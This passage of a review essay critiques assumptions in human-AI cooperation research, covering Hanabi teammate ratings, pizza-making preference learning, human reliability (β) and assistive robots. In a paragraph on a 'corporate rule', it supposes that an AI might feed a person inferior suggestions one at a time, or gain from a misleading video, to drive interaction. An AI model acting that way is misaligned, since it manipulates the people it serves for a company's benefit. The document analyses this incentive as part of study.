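| AI's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| AI's score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
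| Variety of the AI's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's move is linked to the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the AI discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Without the random agent, the team's score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). Two other measures in the table predicted ratings better, but the score did slightly better than the AI's results with copies of itself and much better than its results with unrelated agents. The evidence that score is a poor predictor is therefore stronger than the evidence that other measures are good ones. The strongest measure, the link between moves, accounts for about 11%, and Siu and colleagues fitted it with a more flexible curve than they used for the others. The measures taken from games between AI agents also have only one value per agent, and the seven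 agents differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference people were responding to.

People did react to moves that looked like obvious mistakes. They could press a button to mark any of the AI's moves as questionable, and in 43% of the cases where they marked a card play, the AI already had information showing that the card was unplayable. According to the fitted line, an AI would score 9 points lower on the 35-point teamwork scale if it discarded playable cards in one more move per hundred. This is an extrapolation, because none of the seven agents did so in more than about 0.5% of moves.

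Siu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose reward for good teammates is unlikely, since no measure was a strong predictor even in such a restricted game. They also expect the results to vary between tasks. People may like variety in Hanabi, but on an assembly line they would probably want the AI to do the same thing every time.

This supports asking each person what they prefer, as the Cooperation Game does, but it doesn't show that comparing short segments would be enough. A person can see a wasted trip to the passing station in one short segment, but may need several games to decide whether a partner is predictable.

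### Comparisons are the only evidence

The AI in the Cooperation Game learns about the reward only from the labels, whereas the robot in an assistance game learns from what the human does.

PIE is a method for learning a person's preferences from both their feedback and their actions. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* with a pizza-making task, where the robot passes ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. The robot knows the recipe but not the person's preferences, such as whether the cheese should go on before the sauce. The person can press one button to approve of what the robot has just done and another to disapprove. The robot also treats everything the person does as a choice over the other actions they could have taken. If the sauce and the cheese are both within reach and the person adds the cheese,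 this suggests the robot should pass cheese first next time.

The method used the same preference weights for both players' actions, which assumes that people want the same things from themselves and from the robot. This assumption would mislead the robot if, for example, someone was happy to handle glasses themselves but didn't trust the robot to do it.

Combining the two kinds of evidence clearly helped in simulation, but the results with people were less certain. The 21 participants each made three pizzas, and the researchers then fitted the preferences to the recordings.

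| Evidence | Error in the preference weights, simulation | Error, people | Robot actions that conflict with the preferences, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 0.25 | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| The human's actions | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The overall difference in error between the three methods wasn't quite statistically significant for people (p = 0.07). Learning from both kinds of evidence gave the lowest error, but the robot would have gone against the person's preferences slightly less often if it had learned from their actions alone.

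People in the study gave feedback through button presses rather than comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much the Cooperation Game would gain from the same idea. The gain would probably be smaller if the human kept to a single policy, since their actions would then give the same information in every episode. Still, actions provide evidence without extra work from the human. In the pizza task, people would have had to add the toppings anyway.

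### The human acts sensibly within set policies

The Cooperation Game assumes that the human plans sensibly and follows the plan. Real people have habits that don't help with the task, and they sometimes do things they didn't intend.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a person's habits, such as avoiding onions, come from a hidden reward. Its method, HSP, creates many partners with such rewards and trains the AI with them, so that the AI meets habits that the game's score alone would never produce.

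Later researchers also used hidden rewards, for example in the partners used to test TALENTS. But practice with unusual partners doesn't by itself teach an agent to respond to people's offers. The HSP agent that Biswas and colleagues tested still ignored most offers when either player could do the task alone.

A hidden reward describes a consistent habit well, but not a slip. Models usually account for slips with β, the measure of a person's reliability. The AI has to assume a value for β, and a wrong value distorts what it learns. Suppose a robot initially gives equal probability to a person preferring cheese first and sauce first, and the preferred order has a reward 0.3 higher. The person adds cheese first. With a β of 10, people choose their preferred order 95% of the time, so a robot that assumes this value now gives a 95% probability that the person prefers cheese first. If β is really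 1, that probability should be only 57%.

Candon and colleagues tested the effect of such errors with simulated humans whose β was either 1 or 10. A robot that assumed the wrong value made significantly larger errors in estimating the preference weights. The effect was especially clear when the human was less reliable than the robot assumed, as in the example. In the study with people, the researchers estimated each person's reliability from a practice pizza instead of assuming one value for everyone.

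Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or imperfect humans assumed that the human's policy never changed. This assumption fails when a person is still learning or adapts to the AI. NestRL relaxes it by using training partners that respond to the AI, but they all share a known reward.

### Both players share one payoff

In the Cooperation Game, the AI maximizes the reward model's output, so in practice the two players work towards different rewards until the model is accurate.

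Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, make this gap part of their model. A robot feeds someone, helps them drink, or washes their arm in bed. The human's reward has two parts:

human's reward = task reward + preference reward.

The task reward depends on whether the food reaches the mouth. The preference reward penalizes spilled food, contact in the wrong place, and too much force. The robot starts with only the task reward. It estimates how much the person cares about each penalty from how the two move together, and adds this estimate to its own reward. It also predicts the person's next movements so it can account for them before acting.

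Qin and colleagues report that both task success and the human's reward improved. The users were simulated, so the improvement in satisfaction is a rise in a reward that the researchers defined. The two players' interests don't conflict in this model. The robot lacks information, and if its estimate becomes accurate, it has the same reward as the human.

Candon and colleagues also start from a shared reward but split it into one part for the human's actions and another for the robot's. Each player maximizes only their own part. This split makes learning easier when the roles are separate, as they are in the pizza task, but it can't represent the small kitchen, where the value of passing a bowl depends on whether the human takes it.

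A conflict can arise if the company that makes the AI earns money regardless of how well the human does. Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules a robot could use to choose its suggestion. Under what they call the corporate rule, the robot makes the suggestion the person is most likely to accept. They note that many companies charge for each use of their AI systems and so profit from frequent interaction.

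Suppose a person's current plan is worth 4, and the robot knows of alternatives worth 5, 8 and 10. A robot that shares the person's payoff suggests the one worth 10. If the person always recognises an improvement, the corporate rule treats all three as equally good suggestions, because the person would accept any of them. The robot could suggest them in that order, so the person would have to consider three suggestions instead of one. Each suggestion would leave the person better off, so their answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

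Because both players receive the same payoff, the argument that an AI in the extended game gains nothing from a misleading video is also better supported. An AI with the corporate rule could gain from such a video if it made the person more likely to accept a suggestion. Preference queries can't remove this incentive, because they give the AI information about what the person wants but no reason to provide it.

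### What a simplification can isolate

Siu and colleagues chose Hanabi partly because its rules remove other influences on people's opinion of a partner, such as conversation. A similar defence applies to much of the Cooperation Game. For example, because an oracle does the judging, careless labelling can't explain why returns fell when the human had three policies.

It is reasonable for an experiment to assume that the human knows a fixed reward and follows set policies, that mistakes in the labels are random or absent, and that comparisons are the only evidence. Each assumption removes one difficulty so that the experiment can measure another, and researchers can put the difficulty back later, as Chan and colleagues did when they let the human learn. But their results show that a robot built on the assumption that the human already knows the reward can do worse than no robot, so this reasoning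 does not justify using the resulting AI with people.

The defence doesn't cover the assumption that people notice everything relevant. Random mistakes mostly mean the AI needs more labels, but if people overlook a feature, the AI can learn the opposite of what they want. A test with perfect labels therefore can't show even roughly how well the AI would do with inattentive people. The defence also doesn't cover using the team's score to represent people's opinions, because the same score then determines whether the experiment has succeeded.

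The models also assume that the person's preferences are complete and that the person and the AI share a payoff. If a person can't compare TP with FO, there is no single true reward for the AI to recover, and a higher return doesn't mean that the AI has served them better. A model with a shared payoff leaves out the possibility that the AI gains from something the person doesn't want, so no experiment within the model can measure how often this happens.

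Studying one difficulty at a time also works best if the difficulties don't make each other worse. In Candon and colleagues' simulations, the errors were largest when the robot misjudged the reliability of both the human's actions and their button presses. The person holding the peg may still be learning what they want, overlook the tilt of the plate, and answer questions while steering an arm. Experiments that study these problems separately could underestimate how hard it is to learn from that person.
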